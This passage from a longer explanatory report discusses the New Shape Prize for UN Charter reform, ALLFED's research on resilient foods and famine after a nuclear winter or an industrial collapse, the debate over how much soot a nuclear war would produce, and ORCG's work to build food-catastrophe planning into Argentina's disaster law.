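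| Charter amendment | Yes | No | No |
| Main obstacle | The five permanent members | States must share their votes | Governments can ignore the results |

The jury gave equal awards to a plan for abolishing the veto and to an entry that dismissed the idea as unrealistic. That is defensible if the jury wanted a range of options. But the brief was for a workable model, so the equal awards suggest that the jury couldn't decide how much realism to demand.

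### When a state refuses to comply

A useful test of each design is how it would deal with a country that breaks a rule meant to protect everyone. Suppose the UN agreed to limit coal burning, and a mid-sized country that depends on coal kept exceeding the limit.

Under the plan by Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, the limit would be a law that binds the country even if its representatives voted against it. Officials would first try mediation. If that failed, the Assembly or the Executive Council could take the case to the International Court of Justice, and the country could not refuse to appear. If it ignored the ruling, the Assembly could impose sanctions and eventually send the UN force. The design would probably work in this case because few mid-sized economies could withstand sanctions from the rest of the world. It would clearly improve on the present system, in which a single permanent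 member can veto Security Council sanctions against an ally.

The outcome would be different for Russia, because sanctions would do less damage to a large energy exporter and an invasion of a nuclear power is unthinkable. The plan depends on states having already disarmed, over a two-year preparatory period and a ten-year program in which they all reduce their weapons together. So enforcement would work against Russia only if Russia had first agreed to give up its means of resisting. If the other states set up a new organization without Russia, its laws would not bind Russia.

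In Samarasinghe's model, no new authority could compel a government. She expected pressure from within countries to bring about some compliance, and pointed to the response inside and outside the United States when President Trump announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. Companies and local officials can cut their own emissions, but a government determined to keep its coal plants running can still do so. Zanganehpour's online court would not help either, because its rulings bind only those who have accepted its authority, and a state that breaks the rules has good reason not to. That state's cities might adopt the limit on their own, but they would usually not control the national power grid.

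### From the prize to a campaign for a new Charter

The Global Challenges Foundation had promised in 2016 to promote the winning ideas and help promising entrants develop them. At the end of the Stockholm forum it set up working groups, aiming to present the best results at the Paris Peace Forum that November. The working group of López-Claros, Dahl and Groff lasted longest. The International Environment Forum's *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* describes a working group that began with the foundation's support and was "now evolving into the Global Governance Forum". The three also turned their entry into a book of the same title, which Cambridge University Press published in 2020.

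The Forum, which Lopez-Claros chairs, has pursued the same goal. In 2023 it published a report calling for a conference under Article 109 of the Charter, which lets member states meet to review the whole document. In 2024 it published a full draft, *A Second United Nations Charter*. In 2025 it published an edition of its Global Catastrophic Risk Index, which uses case studies to compare how countries deal with similar risks. In January 2026 Lopez-Claros and Miller described a rules-based system of global governance as a core motive of the Forum's UN Reform Initiative, and again called for changes to the Charter.

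The Global Governance Forum also campaigns for a narrower reform, an International Anti-Corruption Court that would try corrupt officials when their own governments won't. The prize entry had already suggested international prosecution for corruption. Willing states could create the court by treaty without amending the UN Charter, so it may be the part of the winning plan most likely to be carried out.

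The Climate Governance Commission involves some of the same people. Groff became its convenor, and one of its co-chairs is Johan Rockström, who was on the foundation's board at the time of the prize. The commission looks for better ways to govern a single risk. *Governing Our Planetary Emergency* (2023), its main report, urged the UN to declare a planetary emergency. Such a declaration would not require amending the UN Charter, but it would not be binding.

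Both bodies published their main proposals shortly before or around the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, the most obvious opportunity for a reform of this kind. Governments at the summit adopted the Pact for the Future, promising to reform the Security Council and intensify talks about the veto, but they did not call a review conference. In their summary of the Forum's work since 2023, Lopez-Claros and Miller do not claim any influence on the summit.

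Samarasinghe instead worked within the UN's own process. In her remarks to the Coalition for the UN We Need Global Town Hall (2021), she said she had been part of the team that ran the UN's worldwide consultation for its 75th anniversary in 2020. She spoke as a co-founder of Together First, a movement of hundreds of non-governmental organizations that wanted a more inclusive global system. These roles gave her ideas an audience among people who shape UN policy, but it isn't clear how much of that she owed to the prize, since she already led a national UN association and had co-founded a campaign that helped open up the selection of the Secretary-General.

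### Whether a prize can produce reform

Prizes have a good record with technical problems. In *Rise of the Prize*, Evanoff, a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE for a reusable private spacecraft, which drew 26 teams that together spent more than $100 million. The sponsor paid only for success, and everyone could see whether the winner had reached space.

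The New Shape Prize was also cheap, as its awards came to less than $700 per entry. But Evanoff argues that a contest needs objective criteria, and that essay competitions can easily reward the wrong entry because the judging is subjective. Nobody can test a new world legislature before the award, so judges must rely on their impression of the argument. The arithmetic in Samarasinghe's entry was one of the few claims in the winning texts that a judge could have checked exactly, which supports Evanoff's concern.

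Evanoff also points out that an idea still needs someone to carry it out. The XPRIZE team built its own spacecraft, but no entrant could put a new Charter into effect. Only governments can do that, and the Toda Peace Institute's *From Reform to Reinvention* describes how a single state's veto can halt the Security Council indefinitely. Samarasinghe made a similar objection from inside the competition, writing of Security Council reform, "It is not for lack of ideas that progress remains elusive." If she was right, the prize offered money for ideas when ideas were not what reform lacked. The plan by Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff also builds on a proposal for revising the Charter that two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, developed in the 1950s and 1960s.

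The prize also raises a question of legitimacy. Reordering the UN would benefit some countries and harm others, and Evanoff thinks a sponsor who hopes for such a change has a duty to consider the consequences and compensate for harms. He recommends wide public consultation before, during and after a contest. The foundation partly did this by recruiting judges and entrants from many countries, but a private donor still chose the contest's question.

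The organizers wanted to start a debate at the highest levels and find people to continue it, and never claimed that the winning proposal would simply take effect. Carin Ism, the foundation's executive director, told the Stockholm forum that the ideas needed refining and that groups should form to make them acceptable and practical. Ivanova said the competition had "launched a new community of thinkers, advocates and doers". The Global Governance Forum, which exists because of the prize and was still working on Charter reform eight years later, is good evidence for her claim and a respectable return on $600,000 plus some support.

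Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff answered the charge that their plan was unrealistic by pointing to the European Union. Something like it would have been unthinkable in 1938, they wrote, yet six countries founded its forerunner in 1951, after a catastrophic war. A detailed draft could likewise be valuable when a crisis suddenly makes governments willing to act. This is the best argument for funding designs that nobody can yet adopt. But it fits poorly with the foundation's purpose, because a reform that becomes possible only after a global catastrophe comes too late to prevent that catastrophe.

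## ALLFED's research on feeding people after a catastrophe

ALLFED grew out of *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a 2014 book by the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce on how humanity could eat if farming failed across the world. *Alternative Foods as a Solution to Global Food Supply Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Pearce, 2016) then proposed foods that need no sunlight, such as mushrooms that grow on trees and bacteria that feed on natural gas. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED in 2017. Its researchers have since studied greenhouses, seaweed and factory-made food separately and combined them in a computer model of the world's food supply. They also draft emergency plans for governments.

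*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of this work. It defines a food as resilient if it can feed a large part of the world's population, if people can keep producing it during a catastrophe, and if output can grow fast enough to replace stored food before it runs out. Ordinary fishing, for example, could continue in many disasters, but it supplies only about 1.7% of the calories people need. ALLFED helped pay for the review, and its researchers produced most of the estimates for seaweed, greenhouses and factory foods. They published much of this work in peer-reviewed journals, but they also want governments to adopt these foods.

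### Two ways to lose a harvest

An abrupt sunlight reduction scenario is a sudden, years-long drop in sunlight. Smoke from burning cities, sulfur from a huge volcanic eruption or debris from an asteroid impact rises into the stratosphere, above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. The ground cools and less rain falls. Crops grow slowly, and in many places frost kills them before they ripen. Soot from cities would rise higher than volcanic particles, so a nuclear winter could last 10 to 15 years.

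Researchers measure the severity of a nuclear winter in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes, of soot in the stratosphere. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) presents ALLFED's main model of the food supply in such a disaster. It models a worst case of 150 Tg, which would follow if Russia and the United States exploded 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each over cities without overlapping blasts. By the end of the second year, the world's cropland would be 16°C colder on average, with 85% less sunlight and 68% less rain. An earlier study found that crop production would fall by 89% and three-quarters of humanity would starve.

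Rivers and colleagues cite a chance of about 1% a year for nuclear war, 0.01% for a supervolcano and 0.0001% for a large impact from space. The nuclear war figure is by far the least certain, and it covers nuclear war in general, not just the 150 Tg case.

The second kind of disaster is a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. The sun still shines, but farmers lose their fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and fuel. García Martínez and colleagues report that without these inputs yields would fall by about 35% for rice, 37% for wheat, 41% for soybeans and 48% for corn. The causes they consider are a solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded high in the atmosphere, and a pandemic so deadly that workers stop coming to power stations and factories. Jehn, in *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, puts the chance of a solar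 storm like the one in 1859 at 1% to 12% per decade. Such a storm could disrupt power grids across a continent.

A nuclear war could cause both disasters at once. In an EA Forum discussion, *Nuclear winter scepticism*, one participant's own analysis gave a median of about 30 Tg of soot in the stratosphere for a full-scale nuclear war. Suppose a war between NATO and Russia produced that much, the colder and darker climate cut yields by 35%, and missing farm inputs cut them by another 20%. Both percentages are illustrative, but the first is in line with crop models that give average losses of 7% at 5 Tg and up to 50% at 47 Tg.

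The two losses compound because the shortage of inputs removes a fifth of the harvest that remains after the climate losses. That leaves 0.65 × 0.80, or about 52%, of the normal harvest.

A breakdown in trade would make this much worse for some countries. A country that imports half its grain, for example, would now get only 26% of its usual supply from its own farms. If imports fell by three-quarters, they would add only 12.5%, leaving the country with less than 40% of its normal grain. A fall of that size is within the range found by Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes*. Using a network model of the food trade, they found that many countries could lose 50% to 100% of their food imports after a loss of sunlight.

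### Stocks, rationing and animal feed

The world stores enough food for about six months. Since a nuclear winter could last more than a decade, these stocks would mostly give people time to start producing other food. They would last longer if governments started rationing before the coldest years.

People could also waste less food. García Martínez and colleagues report that 13% of the world's food never reaches a consumer, and that shops, restaurants and households throw away another 19%. If prices tripled, waste after the harvest might fall from 24–29% to 6–10%. But the poorest people couldn't afford food at those prices, so the savings would help them only with price controls or rationing. Britain used both in the Second World War, and its poorest people had better diets than before.

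Redirecting crops from animal feed and biofuels to people would help far more. Animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9% go mainly to biofuels. Chickens need about 8 calories of feed for each calorie of meat, and cattle need more than 30. If people ate all these crops, the world's food supply would rise by about 70%, enough to feed 4 billion more people. The corn that American refineries turned into ethanol in 2022 had enough calories to feed 600 million people, nearly twice the US population.

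Argentina has a large meat industry, so it could redirect many of its crops to feeding people. Its crops could feed about 600 million people, 13 times its population, but after meat and biofuel production there is enough for only about 110 million. Redirecting those crops is how the country could reach the exportable surplus that ORCG reported. Even at 150 Tg of soot, according to García Martínez and colleagues, Argentina could feed almost four times its population if it used no crops for meat or biofuel.

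Higher prices would push farmers and refiners in this direction. But many governments require fuel companies to blend in a fixed amount of biofuel, whatever the harvest, so García Martínez and colleagues propose rules that relax the requirement in a crisis. They think it would be easier to stop breeding livestock than to slaughter the surplus, because slaughterhouses could not process all the animals at once. People would also need to replace the vitamin B12, iron and zinc in meat. Cows that eat only grass and straw could still supply about 8.5% of the world's calories as milk, although nobody knows how well the common high-yield breeds would cope with that diet.

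### New places to farm

Even at 150 Tg, large parts of the tropics would probably stay frost-free during the growing season. Farmers there could replace some of their crops with potatoes, wheat, rapeseed and sugar beet, which tolerate cool weather. Rivers and colleagues assume a ten-month delay, with two months until the next planting and eight more until the new crops change the harvest.

If the cold has reduced a country's harvest to a fraction *r* of normal, they estimate that relocation raises it to *r* to the power of 0.8. In the coldest year, this increases the average harvest from 11% of normal to about 17%. Under this formula, a country with no harvest still gets nothing. They chose the exponent to reproduce an average improvement they had worked out separately, so the formula spreads that improvement across countries but is not independent evidence for it.

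The harder problems are practical. Farmers would need huge quantities of seed within months, perhaps including grain stored for food, and would have to grow crops new to them. Most of the seed and expertise is in the cold north, while the usable land is in the tropics, so relocating crops depends heavily on cooperation between countries.

Farmers could also clear new land. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that cropland could double in less than a year. About a quarter of the world's forest grows on gentle slopes and has trees younger than 20 years, which makes it easier to clear. Machinery would probably be the bottleneck. Rivers and colleagues left this option out of their model.

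Greenhouses would go further, since a plastic cover traps warmth and lets crops grow on land that would otherwise be too cold. The designs are simple frames of wood and plastic sheeting, but building enough of them would be difficult. The world had about 1.3 million hectares of greenhouses in 2019, and Rivers and colleagues assume 190 million, almost 150 times as much. Factories may not be able to make plastic film fast enough, and the cost may deter buyers. In a severe nuclear winter, the cover might also block too much of the little sunlight left.

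### Seaweed and factory food

Seaweed tolerates cold and dim light, and farming it takes little more than ropes, buoys and anchors. García Martínez and colleagues report that within a year seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's calorie needs. People could directly eat much less than that, because seaweed contains a lot of iodine and many people lack the gut bacteria to digest it well. Rivers and colleagues limit seaweed to 10% of the human diet.

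Reaching even 10% would mean building 2,100 square kilometers of farms and using 70,000 tonnes of rope every day. In 2016 the world made 223.5 tonnes of suitable rope a day, so output would have to rise about 300-fold. Rivers and colleagues cite a precedent for fast growth in the South China Sea, where seaweed farms expanded from 0.13 hectares in 2000 to 1,500 hectares (15 square kilometers) in 2011. Their plan would require adding 140 times that area every day.

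The last group of foods needs no farming. Wood and straw consist largely of cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people can't digest. Enzymes or acids can break it into sugar, and paper mills already have much of the equipment needed. Rivers and colleagues assume that engineers would start converting two-thirds of the world's paper mills after two months. Factories could also grow bacteria on natural gas and dry them into a protein-rich powder called methane single-cell protein. These factories would take longer to build, but the powder is more nutritious than sugar.

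The costs suggest using sugar for calories and a small amount of bacterial protein to meet protein needs. A day's calories would cost an estimated $0.43–0.91 as sugar and $1.65–2.81 as bacterial protein, but enough bacterial protein to meet a person's daily protein requirement would cost only $0.15–0.25.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) applies the idea to the United States in a harsher scenario, where nobody can grow crops outdoors or raise new livestock. Its author concludes that industrial food could feed the country if there were some warning. Bacterial protein would not provide complete nutrition, so companies would also have to scale up other foods or supplements, which the author calls possible but challenging. The need for a warning is a serious limitation, because nuclear wars and solar storms may come with very little.

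The mushrooms from the early proposals now have a minor role. They provide about 0.2% of the world's calories and cost too much per calorie to replace staple crops, but they can supply vitamin D when there is little sunlight.

The table lists the responses roughly in the order they could begin. The starting times are those Rivers and colleagues assumed for a 150 Tg winter, and the quantities come from them or from García Martínez and colleagues.

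| Response | When it starts | Possible contribution | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks and rationing | At once | About six months of food | Must stretch over several years |
| Biofuel and feed crops to people | After 6 months for biofuel, 12 for feed | About 70% more food in a normal year | Little to redirect where people eat few animal products |
| Cool-tolerant crops in the tropics | After 10 months | About 350 calories per person per day, a sixth of the minimum | Seed, fertilizer, farmers' experience |
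| Greenhouses | Construction after 2 months | About 30% of food needs after the first year | Plastic film, cost |
| Seaweed | Construction after 1 month | Up to 10% of diets | Rope, drying, digestion |
| Sugar from plant fiber | Conversion after 2 months | Cheap calories | Number of paper mills |
| Protein from bacteria | Construction after 2 months | The world's protein needs within a few years | Capital and technical skill |

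Most of this list would be unavailable if industry had failed. People would then depend on simpler measures, such as planting beans and other crops that add nitrogen to the soil, fertilizing fields with ash from waste wood, and running engines on gas from heated wood. They could also extract protein from leaves by crushing them, heating the juice and drying what separates out. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that leaf protein from crop waste could feed 4 to 18 million people in Nigeria alone, but they consider this an upper limit until someone tests the product for toxins. Extracting the protein is laborious, and it tastes bitter and grassy.

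### A model of the whole food supply

Rivers and colleagues combined most of these responses in a single model covering the ten years after a war. For each month, the model adds up the food that a country could produce or take from storage. It then allocates this food to make the worst month as good as possible. "Needs met" means the share of people who could eat 2,100 calories a day in that worst month if everyone else got nothing.

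| Measures taken (each row adds to the one above) | Needs met without food trade | Needs met with food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste, feed and biofuel crops gradually go to people | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stocks | 37% | – |
| People's minimum needs come before animals and biofuel | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

By the same accounting, the world met about 116% of its needs in 2020, so in the best case, a severe nuclear winter would leave the food supply only slightly below that level. Without trade, 32% of the population, or about 2.5 billion people, would be without food even if every other measure succeeded.

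Resilient foods add 17 percentage points without trade between countries and 40 with it. Cold countries with large industries would make most of the factory food, and tropical countries would grow most of the seaweed and relocated crops, often more than their own people could eat. The gain is larger with trade because countries could share these surpluses. Trade would also help countries that run short before most of the new foods arrive, such as Nigeria, where small stocks and a late harvest would lead to a shortage within six months.

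The high figures depend on optimistic assumptions. Rivers and colleagues left out deaths from the war, damage to power grids and ports, food riots, mass migration and economic collapse. They assumed that fertilizer, seed and pesticides would cross borders even in the scenarios without food trade, and that somebody had spent $30 million to $300 million on pilot plants and planning before the war. They acknowledge that their percentages are probably an upper bound on how many people would survive the famine.

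The most doubtful assumption is that trade would continue. Governments banned food exports during the price rises of 2007–2008, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which were all far milder shocks. Rivers and colleagues think most food trade could stop unless countries had agreed beforehand to keep it going. They also see some reasons for hope. A country with spare seaweed would want to sell it, and one with grain might export it in return for food later. A country confident in its own supply would also be more willing to export, so preparing resilient foods could help to keep trade going. This seems plausible, but nobody has modeled how governments would behave, so it is unclear whether the food that could be produced in the model would reach the people who need it.

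### What researchers have tested physically

*Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first experiment to check the crop models behind this work against plants growing in the dim light of a nuclear winter. The researchers grew wheat, rapeseed and potatoes in indoor chambers that reproduced the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. One chamber represented a tropical site, at 18–20°C, and another a temperate one.

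Wheat, potatoes and rapeseed all grew well enough in the tropical chamber. Wheat yielded 2.1–2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of today's global average. These results support crop relocation, which had rested on untested models, but the evidence is thin. The wheat result comes from six pots, three with plenty of water and three with less, and the potato and rapeseed results come from one pot each. The plants also faced no pests or storms and were grown by skilled people.

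In the temperate chamber, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. Blouin and colleagues could still harvest 0.6–2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less from a flattened field. Wheat in a brighter chamber stayed upright, and so did rapeseed in the dim one. Existing crop models don't include stem collapse, so they may overestimate the grain that temperate countries could produce. If so, those countries would depend more on the tropics and on factory-made food, and the scenarios without trade would be worse than Rivers and colleagues calculated.

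Companies already make several of the other foods in normal conditions. Seaweed farming is an established industry, factories produce 140,000 tonnes of vitamin C a year, and some firms sell leaf protein as animal feed. But García Martínez and colleagues say rapid deployment still needs testing. They want trials of how fast crews working around the clock can build a plant, how fast a paper mill can switch to making sugar, and how well farmers cope with unfamiliar crops. These trials would be the most useful next step because every estimate in the model depends on speed, and they would cost little compared with the damage they are meant to limit.

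### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

The case for preparing depends partly on how severe a nuclear winter would be, and scientists disagree widely about that. According to *Accessible Climate and Impact Model Output* (Harrison, 2026), nuclear winter research faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when scientists modeled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They estimated that the war would put 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere.

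Estimates like this multiply several uncertain quantities: how many weapons would explode over cities, how much material would burn in each, how much of it would turn into soot, and how much soot would rise high enough to escape the rain. The last of these depends on the type of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, which creates a powerful rising column. A fire that moves along a front with the wind has a weaker column. The forum participant with the 30 Tg estimate points out that a firestorm developed at Hiroshima, but the fire at Nagasaki was a moving front.

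Modern cities may also burn less than the Japanese cities of 1945, which consisted largely of wooden houses. A contributor to another forum discussion, *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, suggests that collapsing concrete could bury much of the fuel. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a regional war like the one modeled in 2007 and found that too little soot would rise to cause much global cooling. Critics say they can't repeat the calculation because the laboratory's code and data aren't readily available. The agreement among studies that predict severe cooling is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because a small group of scientists did most of the work and many studies of crops and fisheries reuse the same climate simulations.

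The area a blast destroys grows in proportion to the weapon's explosive power raised to two-thirds, so a 100-kiloton weapon is 6.7 times as powerful as a 15-kiloton one but flattens only about 3.5 times the area. If fires spread only as far as the blast, soot estimates that assume an increase in proportion to power would be too high. The forum participant first accepted a small correction for this, then withdrew it because fires start where the heat is intense enough, and the heated area grows almost in proportion to power.

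The choice of targets probably matters more. The 150 Tg scenario needs 4,400 weapons to hit separate urban areas, which is about 40% of all Russian and US warheads, including those in storage. In a real war, many would fall on missile silos and military bases, where there is much less to burn, so 150 Tg looks like an upper limit rather than a typical outcome. The 30 Tg estimate already allows for doubts of this kind, so they don't show that a large war would be harmless.

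Crop researchers disagree less about what a given amount of soot would do. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, by a team at Pennsylvania State University, presents a separate model that includes the extra ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer. The paper projects that world corn production would fall by 7% after a small regional war. In the team's worst case the loss reaches 87%, according to Gizmodo's *Nuclear winter would be even worse than we thought*. Despite that headline, 87% is close to the 89% that the earlier study found for all the main crops together.

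### If nuclear winter is milder

*A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* estimates that at 5 Tg, cropland would cool by only 1–2°C at the peak, though it still calls that unprecedented. A 7% harvest loss would be much larger than any shortfall in the past century, when world harvests never fell more than a few percent below expectations. But the world could cover it by feeding less grain to animals, without building seaweed farms or converting paper mills.

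The 30 Tg example, with 52% of the normal harvest, is closer to the limit. Rivers and colleagues calculate that the world's edible food, before any goes to animals and fuel, comes to 191% of minimum needs. If all of it shrank in line with the harvest, it would still cover about 99% of those needs, so redirecting crops could, in principle, feed nearly everyone without new foods. This rough calculation assumes that people eat almost nothing produced from grain-fed animals and that the remaining food goes to whoever needs it. A poor country that raises few animals on grain has almost nothing to redirect and would depend on others to share.

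In a milder nuclear winter, then, the best investments would be trade agreements, rationing plans and flexible biofuel rules, which all cost little. García Martínez and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and reserve the full range of resilient foods for severe cases. Greenhouses and factories would still be useful insurance against a worse winter or a collapse in trade, but spending large sums on them in advance would be harder to justify.

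Part of the case for ALLFED's research rests on volcanic eruptions and power failures, which are dangers whether or not soot from burning cities would cause a nuclear winter. According to Jehn, ice cores suggest about a one-in-six chance this century of an eruption the size of Tambora in 1815, which caused a "year without a summer". Such an eruption would be a relatively mild catastrophe, and existing food and open trade would mostly be enough to cope with it. A long, widespread power failure would be harder to survive this way, since ships, trucks and ports need fuel and power too. Yet a world without industry could not produce ALLFED's best-studied foods, apart from seaweed grown by simple methods.

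## How national and regional groups bring catastrophe planning to governments

Most of the measures in ALLFED's models depend on governments. Farmers can switch crops by themselves, but governments have to ration grain, suspend biofuel rules and guarantee prices for crops new to the district. In 2023 ALLFED and ORCG, then called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, wrote a plan for Argentina. *Food Security in Argentina* estimates how much food the country could produce after a sudden loss of sunlight and recommends what its government should prepare.

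### Why Argentina, and what the model found

The team scored 14 Latin American countries. The number of people a country could feed in a 150 Tg nuclear winter, without changing its farming, counted for 40% of the score. The share of its own population it could feed and the reliability of its supply chains counted for 20% each. The remaining 20% depended on political stability, government effectiveness and how much the country would gain by adapting its food system. Argentina came first with 0.67, well ahead of Uruguay (0.43) and Chile (0.40).

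These weights favored a country that could feed its neighbors over one whose own people most needed a plan. Argentina scored zero for the gain from adapting, because the team measured that gain in additional residents fed and assumed that Argentina could feed all its residents even without adapting. Mexico had the highest score on this measure but finished far behind overall. The team also left out Brazil because it was looking for Spanish-speaking countries. A reader commenting on the announcement by Sevilla and colleagues had estimated that, within the region, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico would benefit most from preparing.

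Argentina was a sensible choice for a group that wants to prevent a worldwide famine, but the plan is harder to justify to an Argentine minister because most of the people it could save live abroad. The study behind the plan estimated more than a million deaths in Argentina, about 2% of the population and a tiny share of the worldwide toll. The team argued that Argentina would still benefit, because exports would pay for essential imports and a region with enough food would produce fewer refugees and conflicts.

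In the team's model, Argentina would still have a fourfold surplus at 150 Tg if it redirected its feed and biofuel crops to people. If the meat and biofuel industries kept operating as they do now, the remaining food would barely cover people's minimum needs, even with careful management of stocks. New crops and factory-made food would raise total production to about five times what the population needs, and a large expansion of farmland and greenhouses would raise it to seven. The surplus could then feed almost 300 million people in other countries.

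A later journal article from the same project, *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear*, by Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues, is bleaker about what would happen without adaptation. Argentines would each have 1,500 calories a day, well below the 2,100 they need. With adaptation, the country could produce 7,800 to 14,000 calories per person. The two versions differ on the first thing an Argentine government would want to know, which is whether the country would go hungry if it did nothing.

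To reach the highest figures in the 2023 plan, Argentina would have to increase its cropland from 37 million to 72 million hectares in three years, and its greenhouses from 6,500 hectares to about 2.3 million in two. It would have to build about as much greenhouse area every two days as it has now. Michael Hinge, an economist at ALLFED, told the team that greenhouses could triple the price of food and might make sense only for fruit and vegetables. The lower figures are more credible because redirecting crops from animals and fuel needs much less construction and already provides four of the seven multiples.

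### The eight recommendations

The plan has four recommendations on supply and communication and four on food production. The obstacles in the table come from the plan's data and interviews.

| Recommendation | What the government would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Plan supplies with the provinces and find other sources | Pumps need power and often have no backup |
| Rationing and waste | Prepare the legal rules in advance | Officials must first find out who holds the stocks |
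| Open trade | Keep importing and exporting, and guarantee farmers a minimum price | Argentina makes less than half of its fertilizer |
| Communication | Publish one emergency plan in plain language | Few people know that the risk exists |
| Feed and biofuel crops | Redirect them to people and stop breeding livestock | Large farm producers have strong influence in Congress |
| Farming | Move cold-tolerant crops north, add cropland and simple greenhouses | The speed of construction |
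| Seaweed and fishing | Revive an industry that peaked in the 1960s and 1970s | Production is almost nil, and ropes and skilled workers are scarce |
| Factory food | Convert paper mills and biofuel plants, and make protein from gas | Nobody had yet assessed which factories could convert |

Two of the recommendations are poorly suited to the worst case. The plan limits seaweed farming to winters below 50 Tg, and Florian Ulrich Jehn, the ALLFED researcher who studied it, told the team that the sea off southern Argentina would be too cold in a severe winter. Yet the 150 Tg calculations include seaweed. The plan also expects Argentina to buy nitrogen fertilizer from Brazil and the United States, but American exports would probably stop if the disaster began with a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The plan would work better after a volcanic eruption, which would leave foreign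 factories intact.

### A place in Argentina's disaster law

ORCG fitted its proposals for dealing with nuclear winter into Argentina's existing national system for risk management and civil protection, known as SINAGIR, rather than asking for a new institution. The Argentine Congress set up SINAGIR through *Ley 27287* (2016) to coordinate national, provincial and local governments with non-governmental organizations before, during and after disasters. A national council under the president's chief of cabinet approves a five-year plan for reducing disaster risk, which participating agencies must follow.

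This structure suited a small outside group. The law gives private organizations a formal role. The first national plan covered 2018 to 2023, so officials were already drafting the next one in 2023. Proposing a chapter for a document that officials have to write anyway is much easier than persuading them to start a separate document.

The team then narrowed 110 offices in 18 ministries down to ten to approach, all of which deal with prevention or emergency response. Its 11 interviews included four senior officials, from civil protection, the military's emergency branch and the agriculture ministry. They said the national council would hold an emergency meeting, the armed forces would provide transport, and a commission of farmers' groups and provincial governments would handle agriculture. A fund that Congress created in 2009 for agricultural disasters could help farmers move their crops.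 The main new body the team requested was a working group of several ministries.

A chapter in the national plan would reach only the national government, because the 24 provincial-level governments are independent of it and local risk plans are rare. The team cited a 2020 review in which such plans existed in only about 3% of cases.

Silvia La Ruffa, the official who ran SINAGIR, responded with a foreword dated June 2023, two months after the plan. She confirmed that the existing national plan did not cover a loss of sunlight, and she invited the group to register so it could join SINAGIR's advisory council of civil organizations. She hoped the group's recommendations could inform the new national plan, which was then supposed to cover 2024 to 2030. The foreword is unusually good evidence of access because it comes from the government itself, but it does not commit the government to anything.

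ORCG's text then went into a chapter of a technical commission's working manual. According to the Boletín Oficial, Argentina's official gazette, such commissions are the proper channel for updating the national plan. But a new government took office in December 2023, and the officials who had welcomed the proposal may not have been the ones who finished the work.

In April 2026, Argentina's security ministry approved the government's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres* (2026), which covers 2025 to 2029. *Contra inundaciones, incendios y sequías* (2026), El Cronista's report on the approval, describes it as a plan against floods, fires and droughts and notes that 60% of recorded events are floods. Brief news coverage wouldn't mention a minor chapter, so the report doesn't show whether ORCG's text survived. Rare disasters have to compete with floods for funding, and an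 official who sees floods every year but has never seen a nuclear winter has good reason to spend the budget on floods.

### ALLFED's method in other countries

ALLFED set up a policy team in 2024, and its approach resembles what happened in Argentina. According to ALLFED, the team first uses models to choose countries, then looks for local partners and consults them while it writes its proposals. It presents rare disasters as part of broader priorities and works with organizations that governments already trust. It also expects that a country may be easier to persuade after others have adopted similar proposals.

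To make this framing easier, ALLFED's researchers introduced the term "global catastrophic food failure", which covers a sudden collapse of the food supply from any cause. A minister who would not set up an office for nuclear winter might agree to prepare for several bad harvests at once. The Argentine plan came out during one of the country's worst droughts, and rationing rules or a way to pause biofuel production would help in both a drought and a global food failure.

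The risk is that planning for ordinary disasters leaves out the extreme case. A drought plan assumes that the rain will return and that other countries still have food to sell, so it gives nobody a reason to convert paper mills or test which potatoes grow in dim light. A government could adopt such a plan and still be unprepared for the disaster that ALLFED exists to address. The method works best for measures that help in both ordinary and extreme shortages, such as ALLFED's latest American project. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports a grant to promote a mechanism that would automatically pause American biofuel production during a global food shock.

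The table lists ALLFED's main claims of contact with governments. A government official has confirmed the contact with Argentina in writing. The other entries rest on ALLFED's own account.

| Place | What ALLFED reports | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | A full plan for a loss of sunlight, with ORCG | ALLFED, ORCG and the head of SINAGIR |
| United Kingdom | Support for the government in 2024; a commentary on cooperation with Southeast Asia, awaiting publication in late 2025 | ALLFED |
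| Nordic Council | Support for Sweden's presidency in 2024 | ALLFED |
| Australia | A university round table with senior federal officials in 2025 | ALLFED |
| Singapore | A completed study for the national food agency | ALLFED |
| Brazil | First talks with the government about extreme risks, in 2025 | ALLFED |

The Singapore study is the most substantial of the unconfirmed entries. ALLFED assessed how several kinds of food catastrophe could affect the country's import costs up to 2040 and estimated how likely major disruptions were. This is a practical question for Singapore's government because the country imports most of its food. An agency that accepts such a study has at least shown interest, but it may not act on the findings, and ALLFED mentions no decision that followed from the study.

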